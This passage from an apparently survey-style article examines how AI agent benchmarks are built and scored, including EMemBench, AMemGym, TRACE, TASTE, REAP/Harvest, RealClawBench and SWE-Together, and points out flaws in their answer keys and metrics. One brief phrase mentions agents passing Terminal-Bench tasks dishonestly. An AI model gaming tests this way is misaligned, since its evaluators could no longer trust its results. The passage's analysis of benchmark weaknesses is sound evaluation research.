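| Induction | 34.2% | 53.9% | 20.2% | 50.0% |
| Spatial | 50.4% | 54.9% | 24.3% | 34.7% |
| Temporal | 70.1% | 76.0% | 46.5% | 41.7% |
| Logical | 65.8% | 47.4% | 44.7% | 54.4% |
| Unanswerable | 92.1% | 74.3% | 74.7% | 90.2% |

Li and colleagues conclude that induction and spatial questions are the hardest. This is clearly true of Crafter, but in the text games, multi-hop questions were almost as hard as induction questions, and the best system did much better on spatial questions.

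The agents' mistakes show why induction is difficult. One agent had visited 25 places but counted 18. Another said it had collected wood 20 times because it counted every attempt to chop a tree, but only five attempts had produced any wood.

Memory software helped the open models on text games. A-MEM raised Qwen3-32B from 44.9% to 51.9% and Qwen2.5-32B from 40.8% to 51.4%. GPT-5.1 rose only from 49.7% to 49.9%, a difference too small to mean much. The paper's game-by-game text results for GPT-5.1 average 44.1%, which is below both of those figures.

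These are old models, and the revised paper has no results for newer ones, although it cites pages visited in August 2026. Li and colleagues promise a public leaderboard, but their code page does not have one. *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026) is a different test, but its scores are easy to mistake for newer results because its short name is EMem-Bench.

*AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest newer result. It tested GPT 5.2 on traces from web browsing, programming, games and other work, and the model answered 72% of the questions correctly. Zhao and colleagues could not see the hidden state behind these traces, so people had to write all 2,496 questions and answers, 12 for each trace. They used a program to generate questions and answers only for two simulated environments whose state they could access. Automatic answers like EMemBench's are therefore hard to get outside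 games and simulations.

### Mistakes in the answer key

A program doesn't make errors from fatigue, but it repeats any mistake in its rules. For Crafter's navigation questions, the generator finds the way to the nearest lake by starting at the player's position on the full map and searching outwards one tile at a time, avoiding obstacles. When it reaches water, it traces the route back and stores it as the answer.

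One such question asks for directions to the nearest coal in the form "X steps left/right and Y steps up/down". The stored answer is 5 steps up, 4 left, 2 up and 1 left, which doesn't fit that form. A correct answer in the requested form, "5 steps left and 7 steps up", would get no points because the published scoring rule compares the text of the two answers.

The published algorithm has two further weaknesses. It stores only one route to each target, even if others are just as short. When it has a record of how the map changed, it uses the final map, so a stone the agent places at step 150 could change the answer to a question about step 118. Only one of the seven spatial templates for Crafter is for route questions, so these faults can explain only part of the low scores.

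The scoring rule can also give points for wrong answers. For most text answers, it finds the smallest number of letter changes that would turn one answer into the other, divides by the length of the longer answer and subtracts the result from 1 to get a similarity. The agent's score is this similarity if it is above 0.5, and zero otherwise. In the invented log, the correct answer to the question about the key is "north". An agent that answers "south" has two of the five letters wrong and gets 0.6 points, even though south is the opposite direction. If the correct answer were "east", an agent that answered "west" would get nothing, because the similarity is exactly 0.5. The reported accuracy is the average of these scores, so it can differ from the percentage of correct answers.

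Li and colleagues examined some of the agents' errors and attributed them to the agents, not to how the questions were made. But the coal question, which they use as an example of human error, suggests that some questions are flawed too.

### People with and without the log

Li and colleagues also had 11 people play the text games, and three of these people played Crafter as well. Each person answered questions about their own game twice, first from memory and then with the log open. On the text games, they scored 23.2% from memory and 65.6% with the log. On Crafter, they scored 15.8% and 59.2%.

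The low scores from memory are unsurprising, because a text game took about 40 minutes and few people would remember what they were carrying at step 120. People answering from memory left 51% of the questions unanswered. They scored highest on questions about time, at 49.1%, but several of those have yes-or-no answers and are easy to guess.

The errors with the log open matter more, because the information needed was available. Li and colleagues found five recurring causes:

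- People looked at the wrong step. One person answered that a jewel first appeared in the inventory at step 179, when the answer was 66.
- They made a mistake while tracing a long route.
- They missed things when counting, or gave up because the evidence was too scattered.
- They found the right passage but did not copy it exactly.
- They misunderstood the game. One person counted 14 attacks where the game had recorded seven, and Li and colleagues suggest that such people count every time an enemy is near.

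Time pressure may also have lowered people's scores. They had 60 seconds for each question. When Li and colleagues allowed 180 seconds in five of the games, the score with the log open was 71.6%. They compare this with 65.6% at 60 seconds, but that is also the average for all 15 games. Scores for single games ranged from 55.7% to 75.9%, so the choice of games could account for much of the difference. In the original study, people ran out of time on only 3% of the questions.

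The study shows that most of the questions are answerable from the log, but we can't estimate from it how many stored answers are wrong. Two people played each text game, but each player got questions about their own run, so nobody checked anyone else's answers. Li and colleagues report agreement only on which types of question people found hard.

A model may fail to work out the answer even when it has the right evidence. Zhao and colleagues gave a model only the steps that contained the evidence for questions about BabyAI, a simulated grid world, and it answered just 46% correctly. A low score on a memory test can therefore come from poor reasoning, and EMemBench's scores reflect both memory and reasoning.

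The scores could also depend on how well an agent plays, since a more successful run might produce easier questions. Li and colleagues found no consistent link between accuracy and how much of a game the agent explored. In their figures, the correlation between accuracy and the number of goals the agent achieved is about 0.8 for GPT-5.1 on Crafter and about −0.35 for Qwen3-VL-32B. Each correlation comes from only five runs, which is too few to show whether playing well improves accuracy.

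Zhao and colleagues gave the same agent six different memory systems and compared its accuracy on memory questions with its success at tasks. The correlation was 0.96 in a text game and 0.98 in database work. Six systems are not many, but the result suggests that such questions measure something useful.

### Credit for declining to answer

GPT-5.1 with Mem0 scored 92.1% on unanswerable questions in the text games but only 8.7% on multi-hop ones. With the log in its prompt, the same model scored 46.9% and 35.7%. Both Qwen models showed a similar pattern with Mem0. This suggests that Mem0's notes often lack the necessary details and that the agent responds by declining to answer, which is correct only if the event never happened.

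Declining to answer earns credit in the accuracy score. Without the unanswerable questions, the simple average of GPT-5.1's six remaining scores is 27% with Mem0 and 48% with the log in the prompt, a gap of 21 points. The gap in overall accuracy, which includes those questions, is 13 points.

Li and colleagues therefore also report an F1 score, which gives no points for saying "not answerable". It combines precision, the average score on the questions that an agent attempts, with recall, the average score on the questions that have an answer. If A questions have an answer, the agent attempts P questions and it earns C points on those with an answer, then

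F1 = 2C / (A + P)

The invented agents below each get 70 questions that have an answer and 10 that don't.

| Agent | Attempts | Correct answers | Correctly declines | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 80 | 35 | 0 | 43.8% | 46.7% |
| Always declines | 0 | 0 | 10 | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| Declines when unsure | 30 | 25 | 10 | 43.8% | 50.0% |

An agent that always declines gets an F1 score of zero, but F1 still rewards caution. Each time an agent declines, P falls by one, which helps equally whether the question had no answer or the agent would have got it wrong. F1 therefore rewards agents for knowing when they are likely to be wrong, which is useful but different from recognizing that an event never happened.

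The top system on the text games also depends on the score used. Qwen3-32B with A-MEM has the highest accuracy, but GPT-5.1 with the log in its prompt has the highest F1, at 48.3% compared with 47.7%. Mem0 with GPT-5.1 has an F1 of 33.7%, slightly below its accuracy of 36.3%.

A better way to detect a habit of declining is to count how often an agent says "not answerable" when there is an answer. For people on the text games, Li and colleagues report a rate of 2.7% with the log and 9.0% from memory. With the same rate for Mem0, we could tell how much of its 92.1% comes from habit. *MEMORA* (2026), a test of memory for events in first-person videos, reports how often its system gives an answer and how often those answers are right.

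Other systems decline too rarely. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) compared five memory systems for personal assistants. The most accurate one declined only eight times in 972 answers, and 93.9% of its errors were specific wrong answers.

### Planning the facts before the conversation

In EMemBench, the agent plays freely, and the questions are chosen afterwards from what happened. In *AMemGym*, by contrast, Cheng, Ru and colleagues (2026) decide on the questions and answers first, then generate conversations that contain the necessary facts.

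Cheng and colleagues start with a profile of an invented user and have GPT-4.1 write ten questions the user might ask an assistant. For example, one user wants ideas for her monthly bridge gatherings. The best advice depends on the group's size and the guests' ages, so both become variables, each with a fixed list of possible values. GPT-4.1 then plans how the variables change over ten periods and invents events to explain the changes. It also writes a suitable answer for each combination of values. To check each answer, the researchers have a model try to work out the combination from the answer alone, and they keep the answer only if the model succeeds.

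GPT-4.1 then plays the user and talks to the assistant under test. Each session opens with a prepared message that reveals some of the facts indirectly, and the rest of the conversation depends on what the assistant says. At the start and after each period, the assistant answers all ten questions by choosing from four to seven options. In the paper's bridge example, the guests' ages are now mixed, but the assistant's notes still describe them as mostly over 50, and it chooses the wrong advice.

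Because the facts are known in advance, Cheng and colleagues can separate memory from reasoning. They give the assistant the correct facts and measure how well it does with perfect memory. The memory score shows where its normal result lies between guessing and this upper limit:

memory score = (normal score − guessing score) / (perfect-memory score − guessing score)

If an assistant would get 20% by guessing and 85% with perfect memory, a normal score of 46% gives a memory score of 0.4. All the models scored above 80% when they were given the facts, but most fell below half of their upper limit as the conversations grew longer. With GPT-4.1-mini, the best memory software had a memory score of 0.291, compared with 0.203 for the model alone.

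Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the ranking depends on who holds the conversation. When ten memory setups used GPT-4.1's conversations instead of their own, nine changed places in the ranking, and the best fell to fourth. The top four were then within 0.02 of each other, so some of these changes may be chance. Among eight language models without memory software, only two changed places.

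This method relies on language models instead of the game engine that EMemBench uses. The simulated user has to reveal the right facts without contradicting them later, and the prepared advice has to be the best choice. Two team members checked samples of each, rating the opening messages 99.1% for clarity and the conversations 99.2% for consistency. They agreed with 96% and 94% of the prepared answers. These results are good, though outside reviewers might have been stricter.

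Planning also gives every assistant the same questions, as a fixed question set does. This makes scores easier to compare, but the questions and answers can leak even if the conversations are always new. EMemBench's questions are harder to leak, though its templates can still leak. Li and colleagues also offer versions whose scores are easier to compare, which limit questions to the first 50 steps or give every agent the same trace.

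Spencer, who also plans the facts first, argues that answers extracted from finished conversations are often wrong. An outside audit of LoCoMo, a widely used memory test of that kind, found damaging errors in 99 of its 1,540 answers (6.4%). The argument applies less to EMemBench, which avoids most errors of interpretation by taking its answers mainly from the game's records. Its remaining errors are in the templates and scoring rules, where one correction fixes every question of the affected type.

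Benchmark makers can also combine the two methods. *MemArena* (2026) simulates a group of people who meet and talk according to schedules, and it takes its answers from the simulator's log. The designers plan the simulated world, but they don't have to write every fact in advance.

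## How do agents' trial runs become new and harder tasks?

New questions are not necessarily harder. If a generator produces the same few dozen kinds of question about every game, good models will eventually answer nearly all of them correctly, even though no question repeats. Some researchers therefore use agents' trial runs to make tests harder as well as newer. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of benchmarks that no longer separate the best models, recommends regular updates. It adds that scores near the ceiling of a well-designed benchmark may simply mean that models have mastered the task.

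### Exploring outwards from an old question

GAIA tests general-purpose assistants with questions that require browsing the web, reading files and using other tools. By 2025 the best agents were scoring above 90%. *Towards Self-Evolving Agent Benchmarks* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called TRACE to turn GAIA's questions into harder ones. TRACE divides the work among three agents, all running on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B.

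The first agent, the proposer, studies a question and its solution, works out where a solver is most likely to struggle, and explores a little before suggesting changes. The paper's example starts with the question "What is the name of Taylor Swift's debut album?" The proposer finds the video for one of the album's songs and suggests asking about the actor in it.

The second agent follows the old solution to a suitable step, then takes up a suggestion and explores from there with web and coding tools. In the example, it identifies the actor as Tyler Hilton, finds that he starred in the television series *One Tree Hill*, and learns that he also makes music. It writes the new question after it has found the answer. The solver must now identify the male lead from the video and a clue about the series, then name his first studio album. The recorded run is evidence that the question can be solved.

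The third agent validates the result. It repeats every recorded tool call and compares the output with the record, then checks that the reasoning has no gaps and that the question has a single definite answer. The new question must also look harder than the old one. Finally, a separate model, Qwen3-235B, tries the question without seeing the run. If it succeeds reliably, Guo and colleagues reject the question or send it back for more work.

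| Model | Original GAIA (165 questions) | After one round (73) | After two rounds (69) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 45.5% | 26.0% | 17.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 41.8% | 24.7% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.1% | 15.1% | 13.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 25.5% | 19.2% | 17.4% |

The paper's appendix gives the new sets as 123 and 73 questions, but the published percentages fit only 73 and 69.

The new questions are clearly harder for these four models, but they are worse at telling the models apart. The scores spanned 20 points on GAIA and less than six after two rounds, which is too narrow a range to rank the models on 69 questions. None of the four was near GAIA's ceiling, so we can't tell whether the new questions would separate the agents that had scored above 90%.

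The method did better on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. After four rounds, the score of a version of Qwen3-235B fell from 94.0% to 71.7%, and the scores of two smaller models fell from 73.0% to 53.3% and from 56.7% to 39.3%. The gaps between the three models narrowed only slightly.

Some of the new questions have a different subject from the originals. One GAIA question asks for the volume of a fish bag in a University of Leicester paper about feeding a dragon. The new version asks how much fish someone could carry in cylinders made from 5 square metres of metal sheet, with at most 80 kg in each, and the solution requires calculus. Guo and colleagues were pleased with this change, but the question now tests mathematical modelling instead of looking up a number. It also doesn't give the number of cylinders, so two careful solvers might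 interpret it differently.

### Choosing the tools first

*A Matter of TASTE* (May 2026) builds on τ²-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. The agent uses tools to look up and change records, and passes if the database ends up in the right state. The researchers compared their new tasks with a verified version of τ²-bench, in which others had corrected the faulty tasks.

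People who write such tasks usually think of a story first and then work out which tools it needs, so the tools depend on which stories occur to them. The 50 airline tasks in the verified set use only 30 different tool sequences. Tasks reconstructed from existing runs have a similar weakness, because they contain only the combinations the agents happened to use. *A Matter of TASTE* contrasts its approach, which aims to cover the possible combinations, with two related methods, ToolGrad and Trajectory2Task, which mainly aim to produce valid tasks and training data.

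The method, called TASTE, first learns which tools plausibly follow one another. A language model judges sample sequences, and the program counts how often each tool follows each pair of tools in the plausible sequences and in the implausible ones. A tool's chance of coming next rises with the ratio

S⁺(tool | previous two tools) / S⁻(tool | previous two tools)

where S⁺ and S⁻ are the tool's shares of the plausible and implausible cases. Suppose "send certificate" follows a cancellation in 40% of plausible cases and 2% of implausible ones. Its ratio is 20. If "change flights" follows in 1% and 50%, its ratio is 0.02, so the program rarely tries to change a booking it has just cancelled. After training, the judge accepted 86.7% of the sequences, compared with 6.7% for tools picked at random.

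The program then draws 2,000 sequences, groups similar ones and keeps the most central sequence from each group. For each of these, Gemini-3-Flash writes a customer's story and matching database records. Gemini-3-Pro then makes the task harder without changing the correct tool calls. In one airline task, the customer first gives both reservation numbers. In the harder version, he withholds them, has two similar bookings to the New York area, insists on paying with a card that isn't on file and exaggerates his membership level.

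When a task's story is written to fit a sequence of tool calls, the story can be odd. In one, a shop customer asks for the list of product categories three times because the sequence includes that tool three times. The last time, the customer claims to have closed the list by accident.

The table shows how often Gemini-3-Flash succeeded on a single attempt.

| Domain | Model playing the customer | Verified τ²-bench | New tasks |
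|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Gemini-3-Flash | 72% | 34% |
| Airline | GPT-5.2 | 82% | 56% |
| Retail | Gemini-3-Flash | 88% | 44% |
| Retail | GPT-5.2 | 87% | 55% |
| Telecom | Gemini-3-Flash | 90% | 55% |
| Telecom | GPT-5.2 | 94% | 61% |

The paper's abstract describes a fall from 82–94% to 28–61%, but this omits the first row and mixes two measures. The 28% is the rate of success on all three of three attempts, which fell from 68%. On single attempts, the lower range is 44–61%. Other models often lost less. With Gemini-3-Flash as the customer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 72% to 64% on airline tasks, and DeepSeek 3.1 stayed at 47% on retail tasks.

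The new tasks are also longer. The correct solution to an airline task grew from an average of 2.8 tool calls to 11.4, about four times as many. If an agent completes the short tasks 72% of the time and is equally likely to make a mistake at every call, it would complete tasks four times as long only 27% of the time (0.72⁴). Length alone could explain the fall in the first row. On retail tasks, the same calculation gives 75%, far above the actual 44%, so something besides length made those tasks harder.

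A smaller trial suggests that the deliberate traps add most of the difficulty. In AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, four models scored 84% to 86% on tasks built from new sequences, but 50% to 60% after hardening.

Coverage rose most for the airline tasks. The average weighted number of edits needed to turn one task's tool sequence into another's rose by 124%, and the proportion of distinct tool combinations, averaged over combinations of two to six tools, rose by 111%. Some of this increase comes from longer sequences, which have more room to differ. The clearest gain in variety is in telecom, where the number of distinct pairs of consecutive tools rose from 57 to 279 while solutions grew only from 4.5 calls to 6.5.

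### Asking which path was better

*The Tasteful Agent*, from September 2026, uses failed runs as well as successful ones. When two attempts at the same task end differently, a language model looks for the point where they took different directions. The researchers cut the record there, describe both directions in neutral words and ask the tested model to choose. The correct answer is the direction taken by the attempt with the better outcome, such as a higher test result or research score, so no expert has to decide which choice was wiser.

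Other forks come from a single run in which the agent tried one direction, failed and recovered with another. In one example, an agent had to find the formula behind a table of numbers. It noticed that Y was close to 1/X4 and that the remainder depended on X3. It could then either try each permitted function of X3, such as the cosine, or fit a straight line. The agent fitted a line, and its best formula was off by as much as 0.54. It then tried the functions and found that 1/X4 + cos(X3) matched all 1,000 rows. The tested model sees only what the agent knew before it chose to fit a line.

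The better decision sometimes has the worse outcome. Suppose one direction succeeds 70% of the time and the other 40%. Among pairs of attempts with opposite results, the better direction wins only 78% of the time (0.42 / 0.54), so labels based on the outcome would be wrong for the other 22%. The researchers try to remove such cases by having four other models read the full record of both directions, and they keep a question only if all four models agree with the label.

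The final benchmark has 502 questions, and a model must choose correctly with the options in both orders, so random guessing scores 25%. GPT-5.6 Sol came first of 14 models with 59.7%, just ahead of GPT-5.5 with 59.5%. It had also written the questions, which may have helped it. More reasoning made almost no difference. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56.2% over all questions at its lowest setting and 56.0% at its highest. (The 59.7% gives engineering and research equal weight.)

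Models did worst when the deciding evidence came late. They averaged 62.3% when a decisive fact was already in the record, but 21.0% when only later work showed which direction was better. The researchers conclude that the questions require models to predict that later work. A score this close to guessing could also mean that some of these outcomes depended on luck.

The questions can also be used for training. After Qwen3.6-27B was trained on some of them, its score on questions from other tasks rose from 30.0% to 47.9%. Its advice then raised another agent's success rate on 41 coding tasks from 14.6% to 33.7%. This gain overstates how useful the advice would be on a new task, because the model chose between two directions taken from earlier attempts at the same tasks.

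### Hard tasks and faulty tasks

A task that no agent solves may require an ability that agents lack, or it may be impossible to understand. A low pass rate alone doesn't distinguish the two, so *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examines 125 tasks that no agent passed honestly, out of 639 made for a benchmark of command-line work. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) offers a rule: the task is at fault if its tests require something that the instructions leave out, and the agent is at fault if it ignores clear instructions.

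Keeping only the tasks that a model fails increases the share of impossible tasks. Suppose a generator produces 100 tasks, of which 10 are impossible, and a model solves 80% of the other 90. It fails 28 tasks, including the 10 impossible ones, so the impossible share rises from 10% to 36%.

Guo and colleagues' last filter removes questions that one model can solve, so it keeps any that are too unclear to answer. Replaying the run doesn't catch these questions, because it shows that the steps work, not that the question leads to the same answer. The agent that checks the wording uses the same model as the agent that wrote it, and people did not review all the questions. Guo and colleagues take the models' longer responses as a sign of real difficulty, but a model may also search for longer when it can't tell what a question means.

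The filter could explain the whole fall in the first round. It removed 42 questions and left 73, so about 115 had passed the other checks. DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 18 of the 73. If it could also have solved 30 of the 42 easier questions that were removed, it would have scored 42% on the full 115, the same as on GAIA.

*A Matter of TASTE* has a better safeguard. A verifier agent must complete each task after being given the correct tool calls out of order and with some details missing. The researchers tested this verifier on original τ²-bench tasks whose faults they knew. It rejected all eight faulty airline tasks, but its published accuracy implies that it accepted about two of nine faulty retail tasks. If half of the generated retail tasks were faulty, about one in five of the accepted tasks would also be faulty. The researchers also checked the 15 new tasks that no agent had solved and found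 them all valid, which is good evidence that the hardest tasks are fair.

For *The Tasteful Agent*, two people reviewed 100 questions, including 30 that the filters had rejected. After seeing the outcomes, they expressed a clear preference in 172 of 200 judgments, and 170 of these matched the label. This agreement supports the labels, though knowing the outcomes may have made the winning choices seem wiser than they were.

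Even a clear task may be hard mainly for the model that helped select it. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* by filtering test sets against 18 models. Model rankings changed with the choice of filter, and the filtered sets contained too many examples on which human annotators disagreed. In smaller experiments with tests that people had written to fool a particular model, that model did disproportionately badly.

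The newer methods reduce this risk by involving several models, but they don't remove it. In the AppWorld trial, the researchers hardened the tasks against Gemini-3-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which lost 34 and 30 points. Two DeepSeek models that were not targets lost 24 and 30 points, so most of the added difficulty carried over to them.

*The Tasteful Agent* discards a question if all four of its judge models can guess the answer from the wording of the options alone. Before this filter, the judges guessed 76% to 86% of one group of questions correctly. On the questions from that group that reached the final benchmark, they scored 35% to 64%. One judge scored below the 50% expected from random guessing, which suggests that the filter favours questions where the wording leads models to guess wrong.

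### When more rounds stop helping

*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analyses what happens when people repeatedly collect hard cases. In each round, developers train a model, and annotators find the cases it gets wrong and add them to the data for the next model. The models then decide each case by majority vote. The analysis assumes that every model can reduce its error to a small share ε of its current data, but no further.

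The first model is wrong on a share ε of all cases. These cases make up half of the second model's data, so the second model can be wrong on at most a share 2ε of them. Both models are therefore wrong on at most ε × 2ε = 2ε² of all cases. A vote among three models fails only when at least two are wrong. If the original data are representative, the same reasoning for the other two pairs gives a total error of at most 11ε². With ε at 1%, the error falls to 0.11% or less.

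After three rounds, the guarantee stops improving in this way. The data must now cover every earlier group of mistakes, so each group has a smaller share, and a new model can meet its target while getting an old group wrong again. Shirali and colleagues prove that the error can remain at ε²/8 or more however many rounds follow. When they simulated the process on a set of images and a set of sentence pairs, the error levelled off above zero in both, even though a perfect solution existed.

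A more elaborate design runs the three-round process three times, for nine rounds in total, and aims each later run at the mistakes of the earlier ones. This reduces the error to the order of ε³.

Wrong labels make the problem worse. If the share of cases with random labels exceeds ε, those cases soon make up a substantial part of the data, because no model can learn to get them right. The theory concerns models that learn from the collected cases, so it does not limit how often researchers can renew a test for agents. But wrong labels also cause problems in tests, because models will keep failing an impossible task, so each round of selection will retain it until someone checks the task.

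## How are real work sessions turned into repeatable tasks?

A real work session is harder to repeat than a game or a laboratory trial, which researchers can restart whenever they like. The session's trace contains the person's request and the agent's actions, but rarely a complete copy of the files, tools and online services the agent used. It may also lack any standard for judging the result, because the person looked at the work and moved on.

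If other programmers have since rewritten half of the program, the invoice trace no longer matches the current files. The trace also leaves out something the user knew but never typed, that customers have 30 days to pay. To make a repeatable task from this trace, a generator has to recover the starting files, work out a request that a new agent can act on, and find an automatic way to check the result. Four projects from 2026 do this in quite different ways.

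### Meta's REAP: undo the change and ask again

Meta's pipeline, REAP, starts with code changes that developers accepted and merged into the company's codebase. Meta's coding assistant records how much of each change came from its suggestions, so REAP can match the change to the conversation behind it. REAP leaves out changes that came from more than one conversation, because no single conversation covers the whole job. Meta used REAP to build a benchmark called Harvest, which includes only conversations in which the developer wrote one message.

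To recreate the code as it stood before the change, REAP takes the current version of Meta's very large shared codebase and reverses only that change. The usual approach would be to load the old version, but according to *REAP*, this fails because the search tools cover only the latest version, programs such as compilers expire after 30 to 365 days, and some of the indexes needed to build the software expire within days. Once the change is reversed, a new agent receives the developer's exact words and has to redo the work.

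As developers keep editing the same files, fewer old changes can be reversed cleanly, so Meta has to rebuild Harvest regularly from newer sessions. This keeps the tasks recent. However, one of the harness's tools could show an agent the change that was reversed.

REAP then filters out automatic messages and any prompt that mentions the finished change by its number, because an agent could look the change up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorts the remaining prompts into 17 types of request. Meta treats some types as testable, such as bug fixes and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), and discards others, such as requests to explain code.

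The tests go through a similar process. A search service proposes existing tests that the change might affect, and an agent reads each one to check whether it depends on the changed code. The pipeline then reverses the change and runs each remaining test three times. The first two runs only warm up the system, because early runs often fail for unrelated reasons. If the third run fails and its log shows no known technical fault, that one failure is enough for the test to count as fail-to-pass. As evidence that the test passes with the change in place, the pipeline relies on the test having passed when Meta last ran it on the current code.

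Two of Meta's researchers checked the filters by labelling 100 prompts and 50 pairs of changes and tests, then settling their disagreements by discussion. The prompt filter agreed with their consensus 87% of the time and the test filter 86%. Before the discussion, the researchers had agreed with each other on 85% of the prompts and 70% of the pairs, so the filters appear as reliable as people.

That comparison makes the prompt filter look slightly better than it is. When two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, the consensus matches one of their answers, so on average each person must have matched the consensus on about 92.5% of the prompts and 85% of the pairs. By this measure, the prompt filter is somewhat worse than a person and the test filter is about as good.

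Most of the prompt filter's mistakes are rejections of usable prompts, which do little harm. Ten of the 50 prompts it had rejected were usable, while three of the 50 it had accepted were untestable. Three of the 25 tests that the other filter had accepted were irrelevant. The repeated runs should catch most of these, since an irrelevant test normally still passes after the pipeline reverses the change.

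Meta originally ran the candidate tests before checking their relevance. There were so many that it could run each only once, so tests that had failed by accident looked like fail-to-pass tests. An agent could later pass such a test without changing anything. Filtering for relevance first leaves few enough tests to run each several times. When Meta compared the two orders on the same sessions, with repeated runs at the end of both, filtering first produced 132 tasks and running first produced 108. Filtering first kept 95 of those 108 and added tasks in languages that running first had missed, such as Kotlin and Swift.

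In a paper first released in April 2026, five models attempted the 132 tasks three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most, at 58.2%, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were within about a point of it, too close to rank the three. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were clearly behind, and the lowest score was 42.9%. Meta also used Harvest to test its own harnesses. Notes about the codebase raised the score of a basic harness by 6.4 points but didn't help a harness with about three times as many tools.

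### RealClawBench: rebuild the workspace

REAP can reverse a change because Meta still has the code. *REALCLAWBENCH* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses sessions from OpenClaw, whose users might ask for a small web game, a table of data from files or a repair to a program. These sessions have no shared codebase, so every task needs its own workspace.

Lv and colleagues gather the files, software and command settings that a trace reveals and use them to build a clean starting folder. If a task depended on a private service, they replace the service with a stand-in or reject the task. They then rewrite the user's message to make sense on its own, removing private names and hints about the solution. Finally, they write a verifier that inspects the files and output the agent leaves behind. They reject tasks whose results are a matter of taste.

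One released task comes from a session about an educational video on the chain rule in calculus. The agent gets a storyboard and must write a script for Manim, an animation program. The instruction specifies the file's location, seven named scenes and the picture size, and requires Chinese text and a formula. The verifier checks most of these details and whether the script compiles, but it never plays the animation, so a script with almost empty scenes could pass. A good script could also fail, because the verifier requires a standard closing block of code that the instruction, as printed in the paper, doesn't mention.

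Most sessions never become tasks.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| All sessions | 110,170 |
| Sessions in which the agent had tools | 76,155 |
| After removing automatic and system messages | 40,713 |
| After removing requests that were too short, unclear, repeated or contained secrets | 6,995 |
| Sessions with an outcome that a program could check | 5,260 |
| Draft tasks | 414 |
| Final tasks | 281 |

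Filtering this heavily could easily change the mix of work. To check, Lv and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how different two sets of proportions are. It is 0 if every category has the same share in both sets and 1 if the sets have no category in common. If pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of category i, and mᵢ is the average of the two, then

JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ)

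The divergence between the 76,155 sessions with tools and the 281 final tasks was 0.029 for task type, 0.023 for the number of user messages, 0.045 for the number of tools available and 0.023 for the number of times the agent used them. Lv and colleagues conclude that the filtering preserved the patterns of real use.

These numbers offer limited reassurance, because the measure rises slowly at first. If users split their requests evenly between writing files and repairing code, and a benchmark has 70% of one and 30% of the other, the divergence is only 0.030. RealClawBench has five main types of task, so its differences may be spread across more types, but the mix could still have changed noticeably. Some of the change is deliberate, since Lv and colleagues reserved a minimum number of places for rare kinds of work.

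RealClawBench is still much closer than other benchmarks to how people use OpenClaw. In a separate comparison, presumably with different categories, its divergence was 0.146. WildClawBench, which also tests OpenClaw agents, came next at 0.283, followed by Claw-Eval at 0.335. SWE-bench was at 0.615, and WebArena, which tests agents on websites, was at 1.000. The top benchmarks ranked in the same order when compared with a later set of sessions that contributed no tasks. However, the categories come from OpenClaw, so a test of website use could hardly have matched them closely. Lv and colleagues accept that the figures show how closely the benchmarks match one group of users, not agent use in general.

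In mid-2026, 14 models attempted each task three times, for up to ten minutes per attempt. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average at 65.8%, just ahead of GPT-5.5 at 65.0%, and GPT-OSS 120B had the lowest at 42.7%. Opus 4.7 solved 75.1% of the tasks at least once, so some of its failures were on tasks it solved on another attempt.

### SWE-Together: simulate the user

Harvest and RealClawBench give the agent one instruction and no further messages, but real users often send follow-ups. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) analysed 4,782 sessions from programmers who use JetBrains' software. About half contained a single message from the user, but a third contained at least three.

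In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a language model to play the user, because replaying the user's later messages word for word wouldn't work. In the invoice session, for example, the user might have answered the agent's last message with "You didn't run the tests again," which makes no sense if a new agent has run them. The researchers work out from the original session what the person wanted and what prompted each message. After each turn by the new agent, the simulated user reads a summary of its work and decides whether to say anything, so it stays silent about the tests if the agent has already run them. When it does speak, it can ask a question, correct the agent, add a requirement or tell the agent to look at something outside the code.

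Wu and colleagues started with 11,260 sessions from four public collections and ended with 109 tasks. An LLM judge scores the final code against a list of goals that is the same for every agent, and an attempt passes if the goals it meets carry at least 85% of the total weight. They also count how often the simulated user had to correct the agent, treating a hint as a fifth of a correction. In the June 2026 results, seven models attempted each task twice.

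| Model | Attempts passed | Corrections per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 1.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 1.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 1.53 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 1.76 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 2.17 |

The better models needed fewer corrections, with a correlation of −0.92, which is unsurprising because an agent that makes more mistakes gives the user more to correct. The number of corrections is more useful for comparing agents with similar pass rates, because one may take more of the user's time. The models in the middle of the table are too close to compare this way.

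The simulated user was convincing. Four people compared 156 pairs of real and simulated conversations and mistook the simulated one for the real one 46% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. But the simulated user expressed only 71% to 74% of the original person's requests on a weighted measure, depending on the model under test. It may have left some out because the agent had already done the work. The figures were similar across models, which suggests that the comparison between them is fair, but the agents weren't always doing quite the job the original person had in mind.

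### SessionFarmer: join related sessions

A programmer may plan a feature in one session, build it in a second and change their mind in a third. SessionFarmer, which Lu and colleagues released in November 2026, combines such sessions into one task. They used it to make CropChat and CropEnterprise, a private set of 56 tasks from a company's records.

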